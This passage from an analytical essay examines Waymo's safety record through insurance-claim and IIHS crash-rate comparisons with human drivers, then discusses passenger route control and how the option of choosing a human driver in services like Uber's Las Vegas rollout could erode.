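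The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with people driving the latest cars, which have modern safety aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims depend on who was at fault and who files a claim, so they aren't a direct count of crashes.

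In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an independent check, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Until 2025, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, even a scrape, while more than half of human drivers' crashes go unreported to the police. The researchers therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They decided that 22% met this test or might have, and counted the doubtful ones as reportable. Of these crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

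The rates below are crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, excluding freeways.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

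The Austin figure means very little because it rests on two crashes. Waymo and human drivers also split their miles differently between cities, with Waymo doing most of its driving in Phoenix and San Francisco. This is a bigger concern, but it doesn't distort the total much. If Waymo had crashed at the human rate in each city, it would have had about 192 crashes altogether. It had 64, which is 67% fewer.

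Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, partly because nearly half the Waymos that crashed had nobody inside to be hurt. The study can't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. They had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

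The study's data also end before Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways and before the software release that caused the school-bus fault. By February 2026 the company had driven 200 million miles, four times as many as Teoh and colleagues covered. Their paper had not yet been peer reviewed when IIHS released it. Its central judgement, about which crashes people would report, is subjective, though its result is close to those from other methods.

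These numbers shouldn't be applied to other companies, because only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types across all reporting companies, but it can't show how often any of them crashes. Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

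Teoh and colleagues add that a car isn't "safe" just because it crashes less often than human drivers do. The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it is worse than what people could achieve.

Waymo's safety record strongly supports handing over the dynamic driving task, even for a passenger who thinks she would drive better. It gives little support for handing over the choice of route, because the software could drive just as carefully along the main street as along the ring road. Operators could fairly reply that some of the safety may come from keeping to easier roads, since almost half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. A passenger who could demand any road might therefore lose some of the safety benefit, but one who chose from roads the operator had already approved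 would probably lose very little.

Crash rates also leave out much of the harm in San Francisco and Wuhan. An ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late because a robotaxi is blocking it doesn't count as a crash.

### Choosing a human driver instead

A passenger who can't override a robotaxi may still be able to avoid one. On 2 December 2026, Uber and Motional began driverless rides in Las Vegas, where people who request an ordinary Uber may get a Motional car. The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* reports that, according to Uber, customers can always choose a human driver and accepting a robotaxi costs nothing extra. People who use Waymo's own app can avoid a robotaxi only by switching to a different company.

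This choice gives the operator a reason to treat passengers well, but a passenger has to make it before getting in. Elliot Slade would have chosen a human driver after his Waymo went through the cones, but by then he was already in the car. The choice also doesn't help people who never booked a robotaxi, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance.

A passenger who chooses a human driver also accepts that driver's crash risk. At the IIHS rates, average human drivers would have about one more crash than Waymo per 72,000 five-mile trips. Professional drivers may do better than the average, and Motional may not match Waymo. The extra risk is tiny for one passenger with a good reason to want a say in the route, but at those rates a million such trips would involve about 14 more crashes.

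Even if Uber keeps its promise, the option of a human driver could fade, because it is only useful when a driver is nearby. Suppose a city has enough free drivers for an average wait of 4 minutes. If they are scattered evenly, the distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. When half of them leave for lack of work, the wait rises to 4 × √2 = 5.7 minutes. When nine in ten have left, it is 4 × √10 = 12.6 minutes. Some passengers who would have preferred a human driver then take the robotaxi because they are in a hurry, and more drivers leave.

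Prices would probably rise as well. A driver who needs $30 an hour can earn it from three $10 rides. If longer drives to each pick-up leave him time for only two, he has to charge $15 for each. An operator could speed this up by discounting driverless rides, which would make human drivers relatively more expensive even if their fares never changed. Nobody would have to abolish the option of a human driver, and each passenger who switched would have chosen freely.

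Driverless fleets are too small and spread out to put most human drivers out of business, so passengers aren't losing the choice of a human driver on a large scale yet. The Straits Times puts Waymo's fleet at 4,000 vehicles across 15 American cities, and Uber hopes to have more than 2,000 driverless taxis available in 2027. The first signs of a loss would be longer waits for a human driver late at night or at the edge of town, in the places where robotaxis are densest. As The Straits Times reports it, the promise in Las Vegas sets no maximum wait or fare. A city that wanted to preserve the choice could ask Uber for both limits, or at least require it to publish the average wait and price for each kind of ride.
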